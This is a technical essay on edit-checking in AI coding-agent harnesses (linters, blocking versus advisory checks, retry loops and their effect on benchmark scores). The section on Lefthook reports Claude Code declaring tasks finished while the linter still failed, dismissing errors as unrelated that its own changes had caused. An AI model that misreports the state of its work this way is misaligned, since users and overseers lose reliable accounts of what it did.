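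Pyflakes, which supplies Flake8's F codes, checks each file separately, while a language server reads the whole project and usually checks types too. If `prices` is declared as a list of numbers, Pyright, the Python server that OpenCode uses, can catch the mistake of starting `total` with `result = ""`, which Flake8 accepts. A server can also report an import of a function that no longer exists.

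OpenCode's edit tool writes the change to the file, then notifies the language server and waits for diagnostics. Servers tend to send these in batches, with syntax errors first and type errors later, so the tool treats the list as complete once 150 milliseconds pass without a new batch. It drops everything below the severity "error", including warnings about style and unused variables. The model receives a message that the edit succeeded, followed by the errors, their positions and a request to fix them.

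The tool lists at most 20 errors per file, followed by a count of the rest. OpenOxide's reason for the cap is that one malformed import in a TypeScript project can cause hundreds of errors, and listing them all can fill the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

The tool for writing whole files also reports errors in up to five other files. This can catch a change that breaks modules that import the edited one, which SWE-agent's check accepts. The exact-string edit tool reports errors only in the file it changed. If an agent renames `total` in `shop.py`, it learns about the broken imports in other files if it rewrites the whole file, but not if it uses the exact-string edit tool.

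OpenCode waits up to three seconds for a separate server to send diagnostics, then uses the ones it has stored. If the server has not reported on the file before, there are none, and the model receives the same success message as it would for clean code. If it has, the stored errors may describe the version before the edit. Large projects are the most likely to hit the limit, because a full type check there can take several seconds. The same edit can therefore produce diagnostics in one run and none in another, depending on the load on the machine. Tree-sitter, which Aider's linter uses, needs no server and gives the same result every time, but it finds only syntax errors.

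OpenOxide is inconsistent on whether OpenCode separates old errors from new ones. It first says that OpenCode does this for TypeScript, whose language server sends a list of existing errors as soon as the harness opens a file. OpenCode ignores the arrival of that first list. Later, the same page says that OpenCode cannot tell errors caused by an edit from earlier ones. The code quoted on the page supports the second claim. OpenCode stores the first list before ignoring the signal that it has arrived, and each later list from a language server includes all current errors in the file, old and new.

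The cap makes old errors a bigger problem. Suppose a file already has 50 type errors and an edit adds one near the end. OpenCode reports the first 20 errors in the order the server sent them and only counts the other 31, which may include the new one. The model would then receive a request to fix 20 errors it didn't cause and no information about the one it did. OpenOxide plans to have its own agent record the diagnostics before and after each edit and report only the difference, which it describes as an improvement on all three agents it studied. Later versions of SWE-agent already make such a comparison with Flake8.

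### Checks that users add themselves

Several widely used agents now leave the check to whoever sets them up. SWE-agent now defaults to an exact-string editor instead of the one that ran Flake8, and mini-SWE-agent has no edit command to attach a check to. SWE-agent copied its exact-string editor from an Anthropic tool. According to Anthropic's documentation for that tool, the application is responsible for replacing the text and returning the result to the model, so a developer who wants a linter has to run it between those two steps.

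Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran no check after edits in the version that OpenOxide examined. A syntax error comes to light when the agent runs the code or builds the project, or when the user reports it. OpenOxide considers this a deliberate choice that depends on strong models and would be risky with weaker ones. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenOxide inferred it from the absence of checking code, not from a statement by OpenAI.

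Either the model or the harness can be responsible for running a linter, and Oxc's *Coding agents* gives instructions for both arrangements. Oxc makes Oxlint, a linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Oxfmt, which tidies the layout of code. For Codex, Oxc suggests adding lines to `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that Codex reads at the start of a session. The lines ask the model to run both programs after changing code, and to run the linter again before finishing, with warnings counted as failures. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it suggests a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, in this case after Claude edits a file.

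The hook runs the linter regardless of what the model does, while an instruction in `AGENTS.md` works only if the model follows it. The model may skip the linter if its edit seems correct. But the instruction also lets the model finish a change that spans several files before running the linter, which avoids reports of errors that the remaining edits would fix.

Oxc's commands also change files. With the `--fix` option, Oxlint repairs what it can, and Oxfmt reformats the code. This saves the model from spending turns on trivial errors, but the file may then differ from what the model wrote. An agent that edits by matching exact strings could quote its own version, find no match and have to reread the file.

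Diagnostics may also go to the user instead of the model. *Linting on every code edit has stopped*, a bug report from a user of the commercial code editor Cursor, describes a yellow number that used to appear beside each of the agent's edits, counting the linting errors in the file. The number had disappeared, and the user complained that the errors no longer led to corrections as they once had. The report is weak evidence about Cursor, because the user was unsure whether Cursor had changed or an extension was missing, but it illustrates how hard it can be for the user of a commercial agent to know whether a check is running.

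An advisory check works only if the agent acts on the report. *Forcing Claude Code to Reliably Pass Lint with Lefthook*, by a developer of the database-design tool Liam, describes sessions in which Claude Code finished its task while the project's linter was still failing. The agent had linted only the files it had changed and dismissed the other errors as unrelated, but the developer found that most of them came from changes in the same session. This is one team's experience, without counts, but an agent can easily make this mistake if its tools don't separate old errors from new ones.

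Lefthook, the program in the title, runs commands at set points in the git workflow, such as just before a commit, and can stop the commit if a command fails. A pre-commit check blocks errors, as SWE-agent's does, but it applies to a finished set of changes. The agent can delete an argument and then repair its uses, or leave a `try` block half built for several turns, as long as everything passes by the time it commits. Until then, nothing prevents it from building on a broken file.

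## What happens after an edit is refused

Yang and colleagues expected their blocking check to stop errors from spreading and to speed up recovery. A bad edit can lead to further errors through the file or through the transcript, the record of commands and results that the model reads before each turn. The check removes the edit from the file but leaves it in the transcript.

### Cascades in the file and in the transcript

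A cascade in the file happens when later edits build on broken code. Suppose the agent wants to change line 4 of `shop.py` to `result += p or 0` but gives line 3 by mistake. Without a check, the new line overwrites the `for` line:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
        result += p or 0
        result += p
    return result
```

Python reports an unexpected indent on line 3, so the agent moves that line four spaces to the left. Python then reports the same error on line 4, and the agent moves that line too. The file now parses, but the loop is gone and `p` is undefined, so every test that calls `total` fails. Each edit was a reasonable response to the latest error message, but the function is harder to repair than it was after the first mistake.

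SWE-agent's check would refuse the first edit and restore the `for` line, so the next edit would not build on the broken code. This protection follows from the check's design and needs no experiment to confirm it, but it covers only the listed errors in changes made with the `edit` command.

In a transcript cascade, failed attempts make further failures more likely because the model keeps reading them. Refusing an edit can't prevent this and may contribute to it. The model's command, including the faulty code, stays in the conversation, and SWE-agent's error message repeats the code. SWE-agent later collapses old command outputs to a single line but keeps the model's thoughts and commands, so after five refusals in a row the conversation still contains at least five faulty edits. By contrast, after replies it can't parse as commands, SWE-agent drops all but the first error message once the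 model sends a valid command.

### How often GPT-4 Turbo recovered

Yang and colleagues counted failed edits in SWE-agent's runs on the full SWE-bench, using GPT-4 Turbo with the syntax check on. The model dates from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they are unusually detailed. The researchers counted a run of failed edits as a recovery if the agent's next command was an accepted edit, and as a failure to recover if it was not an edit.

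| | All runs | Runs that resolved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 2,294 | 286 |
| Runs with at least one failed edit | 1,185 (51.7%) | 113 (39.5%) |
| Most failed edits in one run | 33 | 26 |
| Recoveries | 810 | 104 |
| Failures to recover | 555 | 31 |
| Average failed edits before a recovery | 2.2 | 2.03 |
| Average failed edits before a failure to recover | 5.59 | 4.22 |

The paper gives 31.5% as the share of resolved runs that had a failed edit, but 113 of 286 is 39.5%. Runs with a failed edit resolved 9.5% of their tasks, and runs without one resolved 15.6%. A long or difficult fix gives the agent more chances to make a syntax error and is also harder to get right, so this difference does not show that refusals caused the agent to fail those tasks.

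An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding. After one failed edit, the chance fell to 57.2%. These figures imply that the harness refused about 22% of edits on the first try.

The agent probably did recover in some of the remaining 42.8% of cases, which Yang and colleagues describe as ones where it "never recovers". They count an agent as having failed to recover if it responds to a refusal by scrolling up to read the rest of the function, even if it then makes a correct edit. In the pvlib example, the error message showed too little of the function to fix the problem, so reading more of the file would have been the sensible next step.

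The failed runs on SWE-bench Lite provide clearer evidence of agents getting stuck. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 of these runs by cause, and it put 23.4%, or about 58 runs, in a category for agents that kept making failing edits without recovering. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers' own on 87% of a sample of only 15 runs. In the runs where agents got stuck, the check kept broken code out of the repository but did not stop the agent from writing more of it. The check was on in all 248 runs, so the labels can't show whether it made such loops more or less common.

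### Why falling recovery rates do not prove a cascade

The chance of recovery kept falling as failed edits accumulated. Each failure may have made the next more likely, but the same pattern would appear if some edits were harder to fix than others.

Suppose the harness has refused 100 edits. Half are easy to fix, with a 0.8 chance of success on each retry, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. Each edit's chance stays the same after a failed retry, so one failure doesn't cause another.

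| Retry | Easy edits left | Hard edits left | Expected number fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 1.6 + 6.4 = 8 | 24% |

The success rate falls because the easy edits leave the pool first. With more retries it approaches 20%, the rate for hard edits alone.

SWE-agent's results contain an example of this selection effect. Yang and colleagues ran the agent six times on SWE-bench Lite and reported the share of tasks solved at least once in one to six runs. Those shares imply that the first run solved 17.9% of the tasks, and that the next five runs solved 7.3%, 4.5%, 3.2%, 2.4% and 2.0% of the tasks that all earlier runs had failed. The runs shared no transcript, so earlier failures could not have influenced later attempts, and the steep decline comes from the tasks that remained.

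The gap between 2.2 and 5.59 failed edits also has several possible explanations. If every refused edit had the same chance of success on the next turn, and the agent always had the same chance of turning to something else, recoveries and failures to recover would follow equally long runs of failed edits on average. They did not, so at least one of these chances varied. Some edits may have been harder than others, earlier failures may have affected later attempts, or the agent may have become more willing to abandon an edit after several refusals.

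*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula that separates the two explanations:

*q*ₜ ≈ *q*ₜ(clean) + *c* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q*ₜ is the chance of failure at step *t*, *q*ₜ(clean) is the chance if every earlier step had been correct, and *c* measures how strongly earlier errors raise that chance. A cascade in the transcript means *c* is above zero. If *q*ₜ(clean) is 0.1 at every step and *c* is 0.2, the chance of failure roughly doubles, to about 0.21, by the fifth step. In the example with 100 edits, *c* is zero and the failure rate still rises, because the edits that remain have a higher *q*ₜ(clean). The paper also notes that a positive *c* doesn't guarantee a rising failure rate when step difficulty varies. It offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate *c* from data.

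*Why Retrying Fails* (Zhanfu Yang, 2026) models an agent whose error rate rises after a failed attempt because the attempt stays in its context. The main evidence comes from the company Verdent, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, three attempts should have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts left in context and calculates that they made an error at each step 7.1 times as likely.

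The same paper reports larger shortfalls for two agents that started each retry afresh. OpenHands, for instance, solved 44.1% of tasks within five attempts, while the independence formula predicts 79.0%. Zhanfu Yang attributes those shortfalls to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's shortfall. The model's close fit to the Verdent score doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model has one adjustable number for retries and only one result to match. The model also assumes that the three attempts shared a context, but Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines the score only as the share of tasks resolved within three attempts.

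### The repeated Ruby code in OpenHands

Issue 2220 in the OpenHands repository, the discussion that led the project to adopt Aider's linter, contains what looks like a cascade in the transcript. A contributor testing the linter reported that the agent wrote Ruby code with a syntax error, received the refusal and then repeated the faulty code. Rewording the message didn't help. The code was:

```ruby
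def print_hello_world()
  puts 'Hello World'
```

The linter correctly reported an error, because a Ruby method has to close with `end` and this one doesn't. The line number it gave, 0, was wrong.

The repetition may have another cause. In the thought that accompanied the edit, the agent said it would write "the Ruby code with the syntax error" into the file. The contributor had probably asked for broken code to see whether the linter would catch it. If so, the agent may have followed that instruction instead of the message to remove the error. The case shows that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair, but it is weak evidence that the model was copying its own failed attempt.

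### Experiments that put errors into the context

To distinguish a cascade of errors from a task that is simply hard, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and change only the errors the model sees. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

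The models became less accurate as the number of errors in the history grew. Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not ones full of mistakes. But Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

A refused edit differs from this setup in two ways: the model is told that the edit failed, and it has to retry the same step instead of moving on. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a refused edit. It tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, giving them each problem either alone or with a wrong draft solution that the model had to check first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points with a wrong draft. On the code-reasoning problems,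 Qwen3-32B dropped from 75.8% to 54.9%. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5's results on four sets of competition problems ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about six.

The researchers then labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the models not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. In a number puzzle, the new attempts were still structurally closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. So extended reasoning does not always prevent an error in the context from misleading a model, at least when the error concerns the same problem. A linter's message is more helpful than a bare label, though, because it identifies the kind of error and its location.

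*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested real error messages, but on very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how likely a model was to choose a particular failing action, both before the attempt and after the transcript recorded the action and the resulting error. In simulated tool calls, the action's probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54, although error messages are meant to lower it. After the failure, the models' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before.

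To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. The text of the failed call alone still produced 83% of the effect. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the interpreter's error message steered the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the program's own text drew them toward it far more strongly.

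The experiment's design, like the size of the models, limits how far the results apply to SWE-agent. Gumaan planted the failing actions so that every model would face the same ones, and none of the models would have chosen the planted tool calls as its first answer. The rate of exact copies therefore started at zero and could only rise. In SWE-agent, the model has just chosen the edit that is refused, so that edit was already likely before the refusal.

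*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect on multiple-choice questions, where models became more consistent in their choices after seeing wrong answers in their context. This could make a loop of refused edits harder to escape, since a model that varies its attempts less is less likely to find one that works.

### Removing failed attempts from the transcript

Even if failed attempts in the transcript do harm, deleting them can increase repetition. In Gumaan's tests, it was the worst option tested on this measure and multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6. Deleting the attempt returns the model to the context in which it made the mistake, so a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same mistake again. SWE-agent would be vulnerable to this if it deleted failed attempts. Its syntax check already restores the file, and Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at temperature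 zero, which favours the most likely output.

An instruction not to repeat a failed call, similar to one that SWE-agent's developers added to their refusal message, made almost no difference to the effect. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

They also found, informally, that GPT-4 Turbo repeated itself less when the message included the rejected code, whereas Gumaan's results suggest leaving that code out. Both may be right for the models they tested, because a capable model can compare the rejected code with the diagnostics and find its mistake, while a very small one may mostly copy the code. In SmolLM2, the only model family Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger models were less likely to repeat the failed action.

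Some harnesses could show the model less of its history. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B made fewer mistakes when it saw only the most recent turns, but their task didn't require it to remember anything older. A coding agent often needs what it read 20 turns ago. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared agents with and without a refreshed context, giving each group 20 attempts of up to 60 calls. Refreshing the context changed how the runs failed, but no run succeeded with it and only one did without it. Twenty attempts per group are too few to rule out a benefit, though a refreshed context can't help an agent that doesn't know how to solve the task.

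### Failed edits in newer agents

Edit loops seem to have become much rarer. *RepoLaunch* (2026) examined failed runs of several coding agents with newer models and found that fewer than 4% involved a loop of edits and errors. It compares this with the 23.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and attributes the drop to stronger models. The comparison is rough because the tasks and failure categories differ, and a language model again assigned the labels, which differed from manual ones by up to 20%. A decline is still plausible. Blocking checks probably contributed little to it, since the agents tested included SWE-agent and OpenHands, neither of which now lints edits by default.

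Anthropic had already observed that its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions where older models repeated the same mistake. It based this on reading the model's attempts, not on counts.

Most edit errors in current agents come from the exact-string tool, not from a linter. *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13% of exact-string edits failed in production data from the coding-assistant company Sweep. In 77% of those cases, the text the agent wanted to replace wasn't in the file. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) attributes such mismatches to differences in formatting or whitespace, and says the other typical cause of failed exact-string edits is text that occurs more than once. These errors don't count as failed edits here, but like refusals, they leave an unsuccessful command in the transcript.

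Agents can also loop when the harness accepts their edits, although the two examples here are single reports. In *Unrestricted loop of linter errors*, a Cursor user describes an agent that kept fixing the same linter errors and then undoing its own fix. In *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, Cursor's support team says the model didn't recognise that its edits were already in the file and kept applying them. The team suggested that starting a new chat could help.

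A refusal at least makes an error hard to overlook. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. But an agent can respond to an error and still misdiagnose it, and repeatedly fixing the wrong cause accounted for 39% of all wasted execution in the same study.

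An agent can still make that mistake when a check blocks its edit. In the `shop.py` example, the linter would report an unexpected indent, although the real error was the line number. If the model resubmits the code with four fewer spaces but still targets line 3, the linter reports an unexpected indent on line 4 and the harness refuses the edit again. The file is still intact, but the agent has used two turns without discovering that it is editing the wrong line.

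## How much the checks raise the share of tasks solved

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of SWE-agent's check by running the agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with each of three sets of editing tools, always using GPT-4 Turbo.

| Editing tools | Tasks solved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| `edit` command with linting | 54 | 18.0% |
| `edit` command without linting | 45 | 15.0% |
| No `edit` command | 31 | 10.3% |

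Without the `edit` command, the model had to change files through the shell. An `edit` command that applied every change as written and displayed the updated file let the model solve 14 more tasks, and adding the linter let it solve another 9.

The version without linting neither refused edits nor reported errors, so the 3-point gap reflects the combined effect of doing both. The ablation did not include an advisory check like Aider's, which reports errors without refusing the edit.

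In the same experiments, keeping every old command output in full, instead of only the last five, also lowered SWE-agent's score by 3 points. Showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered it by 5.3 points, and using a search tool that presented results one by one lowered it by 6.0. Each figure comes from removing or changing one part of a finished design. Yang and colleagues had chosen the viewer size, the treatment of old outputs and the temperature by testing combinations on development tasks. An agent tuned from the start to work without a linter might have lost less than 3 points.

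Some of the gain could come from unfinished runs. When a run reached its $4 limit, the harness submitted whatever changes the agent had made so far, and with the check on, those changes are less likely to leave a file that won't load. On the full SWE-bench, 31% of all runs and 7% of those that resolved their task reached the limit. If Lite followed the same pattern, about 4 of the 54 solved tasks came from interrupted runs, which could explain part of the nine-task gap but probably not all of it.

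### Whether nine tasks could be chance

The six runs of the version with linting, mentioned in the previous section, show roughly how much the score varies by chance.

On average, one run solved 17.94% of the tasks, and two runs together solved 23.89%. The difference, 5.95%, is the chance that a randomly chosen task fails in the first run and succeeds in the second. That is about 18 of the 300 tasks. By symmetry, about 18 others succeed only in the first run, so two runs of the same agent get different results on about 36 tasks.

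The same figure gives the expected spread of the scores. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the agent solves task *i* in one run. The two published averages are then

one run: average of *p*ᵢ = 0.1794

two runs: average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)² = average of 2*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ² = 0.2389

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is the variance of a single task's outcome. If the tasks vary independently of each other, the standard deviation of the resolve rate in one run is

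√(0.0595 / 300) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.0 points, assuming the version without linting varies about as much. The observed gap of 3.0 points is therefore 1.5 standard deviations. If linting had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7.

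The average of the six repeated runs is a slightly better basis for comparison because it is more reliable than any single score. The version without linting scored 2.9 points below that average. This difference is 1.9 times its standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The six scores were also closer together than this calculation predicts. They ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, about a third of the expected 1.4. If 0.49 were the true figure for both versions, a gap of 3 points would be more than four standard deviations and almost certainly real. But results on individual tasks did change from run to run, and the gains and losses happened to cancel out. If tasks vary independently, six runs would be this close only about one time in 50. That casts some doubt on the assumption of independence, but six scores are too few to establish that the true standard deviation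 is much lower than 1.4 points.

Linting probably helped GPT-4 Turbo, but how much is uncertain. Averaging three runs of each version would have reduced the standard deviation of the difference from 2.0 points to about 1.2.

### EviACT's compile gate

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, ran each version of their agent three times on the same 300 tasks, with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their agent, EviACT, fixes bugs in four fixed stages:

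1. **Setup.** The harness runs a test that reproduces the bug and saves the failure log. On SWE-bench, a language model writes this test from the issue text.
2. **Localize.** The harness matches names and locations in the log against an index of the code. It then selects the three passages most likely to contain the bug, and the model may edit only those.
3. **Patch.** The model writes a patch, and a compile gate checks it.
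4. **Verify.** The harness reruns the test from the first stage. If it passes, the harness runs the wider test suite to find out whether the patch broke anything else.

Meng and colleagues say the system has three guardrails: the restriction to selected passages, the compile gate and the requirement that the reproducing test pass first. If patches keep failing that test, the harness returns to the second stage and selects new passages.

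The compile gate multiplies three values, each of which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

gate = (the patch is well formed) × (it applies cleanly) × (the result compiles)

In the earlier example of the function `total` in `shop.py`, a patch that misquotes the `for` line will not apply, and one that indents `return` by three spaces applies but does not compile. A patch that starts `result` at 1 passes all three parts of the check, although every total will be wrong. After a failure, the harness gives the model the type of error, the relevant compiler output and, where it can identify one, the affected file or part of the patch. The model then writes another patch.

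EviACT checks a complete set of changes, as Aider does, which avoids SWE-agent's ordering problem. If the check fails, it rejects the changes, as SWE-agent does. It applies each patch to a clean copy of the repository, so nothing from a rejected patch carries over to the next attempt.

The gate also rejects patches that are badly formatted or do not match the file. SWE-agent's line-range command can't produce either error, because the model supplies only line numbers and new text. But compiling a Python file does not reveal undefined names, such as those in the pvlib example. The two checks overlap mainly on syntax errors.

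| EviACT version | Average resolve rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 68.3% | 1.0 |
| Selected passages only | 70.3% | 1.3 |
| Compile gate only | 75.5% | 2.0 |
| Reproducing test only | 75.2% | 1.0 |
| All three, advisory | 72.7% | 1.3 |
| All three, blocking | 81.0% | 2.0 |

The compile gate alone raised the share of tasks solved by 7.2 percentage points, or about 22 tasks. Based on the spread of the three runs, the standard error of this difference is about 1.3 points, so chance is a much less plausible explanation here than in the SWE-agent ablation.

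It is less clear how much of the gain came from catching syntax errors. With the compile gate on, the agent listed a correct file among its top three in 58% of tasks, up from 46%. The reason for this rise is unclear, since a compiler error doesn't show where the original bug is. But finding the right file more often would by itself raise the resolve rate. Some of the 7.2 points may also come from patches that would not apply.

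The benchmark may also have favoured the design. Meng and colleagues note that Lite includes only issues whose original fix changed one file in at most three places, which suits an agent that writes short patches to a few passages. They ran the ablation only on Lite and only with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Information and enforcement

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment comparing blocking and advisory versions of EviACT, a comparison missing from the SWE-agent ablation. In the advisory version, the harness still selected passages, compiled each patch and ran the reproducing test, but it only added the results to the model's context. The model could edit passages the harness had not selected, and a patch with a known syntax error could go on to testing. Both versions used the same model, tasks, prompts and budgets.

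The three resolve rates separate the value of the information from the value of enforcing it:

- Information: 72.7 − 68.3 = 4.4 points
- Enforcement: 81.0 − 72.7 = 8.3 points

Enforcement therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain of 12.7 points. It also lowered the agent's cost per task to $0.01, from $0.034 for the advisory version.

Meng and colleagues tested the difference by comparing results task by task, counting a task as solved if a version succeeded in at least two of its three runs. The blocking version solved 42 tasks that the advisory version did not, and the advisory version solved 11 that the blocking version did not. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if enforcement made no difference. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 5.7 to 11.1 points. SWE-agent's published totals don't include these task-by-task counts, so the same test isn't possible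 for its results.

The 11 tasks solved only without enforcement may reflect random variation, or enforcement may have hurt in some of them. For example, if the bug lies outside the three selected passages, the blocking version can't fix it until repeated failures trigger a new selection.

The 8.3 points cover all three guardrails, and Meng and colleagues did not test an advisory version of the compile gate alone. The share of tasks solved was 2.8 points higher with the blocking compile gate alone than with all three guardrails in advisory form. If the compiler's messages alone help no more than the messages from all three guardrails together, then at least 2.8 of the compile gate's 7.2 points came from enforcement. This rough lower limit is itself uncertain, because the standard error of the 2.8-point difference is about 1.4 points.

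EviACT's result also doesn't show that SWE-agent's refusals are better than Aider's reports, because EviACT and SWE-agent enforce their rules at different times. EviACT does so when the model has finished a patch and is about to test it, when a syntax error is almost always a mistake. SWE-agent does so after every edit, when the error may be a deliberate step in a longer change.

Enforcement also made little difference for the larger of two models in another recent experiment. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a harness built around two small models, with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters. For the larger model, removing either the four rules that blocked actions outright or the gate that controlled when the agent could finish changed the development score by no more than noise. Removing a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered the score more. For the smaller model,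 removing the gate lowered the score on held-out tasks by 7.7 points. These rules were not syntax checks, but the results make it hard to treat EviACT's 8.3 points as a general figure for enforcement.

More linter feedback can make results slightly worse. *LintEval* (2026) tests whether models can fix the problems that a linter reports in a file without changing what the code does. It gave three models three rounds of linter feedback in a mini-SWE-agent loop. All three removed more of the reported problems, but slightly fewer of their revised files passed the tests. A model that works through a long list of minor warnings has more chances to break working code, which is one reason to limit a check to a few serious errors, as SWE-agent and Aider do.

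The wording of the error messages also matters. In *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop*, Rossi and Prestwich (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini translate 80 optimisation problems into a new modelling language. They started from a stripped-down system that solved 10% of the problems. Adding the line number to a bare "syntax error" message had a negligible effect, while a message that also explained the error and how to fix it raised accuracy by 21.2 percentage points.

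### Whether stronger models need the check

A syntax check can help only if the model makes syntax errors, and stronger models make fewer. In EviACT, the compile gate rejected an average of 2.66 patches per task with GPT-4o but 0.8 with Claude Opus 5.5. In *LintEval*, code that would not build accounted for 40.8% of failures for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, but 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which examined 4,000 agent runs, also found more editing failures in weaker models than in stronger ones such as Claude 4.

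The EviACT figures probably overstate the improvement in syntax. They count rejections per task, not per patch, and a model that finds the right fix early submits fewer patches for the gate to reject. EviACT resolved 49.5% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 95.7% with Claude Opus 5.5. The rejections also include patches that were badly formatted or did not apply.

Even a large drop in errors need not make the check less valuable, because a stronger model has more to lose from each one. The gain from a perfect check is roughly

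(share of runs that an unnoticed error would ruin) × (chance of solving those tasks without the error)

Suppose syntax errors would ruin 20% of a weak model's runs, and the model would otherwise have solved 15% of those tasks. A check that prevents these errors then raises the share of tasks solved by 3 percentage points. If a strong model makes such errors in only 5% of its runs but would otherwise have solved 80% of those tasks, the check adds 4 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why the gain can't be estimated from counts of rejected edits alone. The strong model is also more likely to notice an error when it runs the code, so fewer of its errors would ruin a run without the check.

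The two ablations on Lite don't show a decline either. The checks added 3.0 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 7.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the checks and agents differed too much for a direct comparison. The choice of model made a far larger difference. On Lite's 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with SWE-agent's linter, while Meng and colleagues measured 66.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't check edits.

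Compiler feedback has also helped recent models on a different task. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) had models write fuzzing programs, which feed many generated inputs to software to find crashes. Giving the models build errors to fix raised the share of useful programs for all five frontier models tested, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73% to 79%, and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 gained more, going from 67% to 76%. The test measured the combined effect of showing models the error messages and requiring their programs to build, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

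A check can also help when it finds nothing wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Anthropic models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Without a checking tool, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary changes in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the three to run, made unnecessary edits in 80% of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When a tool checked the code against a set of rules and reported no violations, none of the models changed anything in any run. The request to fix the code probably encouraged the unnecessary edits, and the tool checked rules other than syntax. Still, the result suggests that even a stronger model may need an outside signal to leave correct code unchanged.

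### Comparisons of whole sets of tools

No later study appears to have repeated the SWE-agent ablation with a current model by switching off only the linter. The closest comparisons change other tools along with the linter.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with an advisory check. After the agent edits or writes a Python file with a file tool, the harness runs a linter or, failing that, a plain syntax check, and adds any syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports to the tool's result. They compared this set of tools with a shell-only version, running four models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

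| Model | Verified, predefined tools | Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, predefined tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the predefined tools helped the smallest model most and the largest not at all. On Verified, the 550B model solved 3.6 points more with only a shell, at about half the cost, and the difference in tasks solved was statistically significant. With the predefined tools, Mistral's model did about as well as the 550B model, but without them it lost 23.2 points on Verified. The three Nemotron models therefore aren't enough to conclude that the tools, including the diagnostics, become unnecessary as models improve.

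The diagnostics probably explain little of either large loss. The shell-only version also removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, and the rule that the agent must read a file before changing it. Nemotron-3 30B often tried to call the missing tools, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its runs ended after such calls. With only a shell, 32.8% of Mistral's runs on Verified ended without any edit, compared with 1.2% with the predefined tools. A check on edits can't help a run that makes none, and the extra 31.6 percentage points of such runs are more than enough to account for the whole gap.

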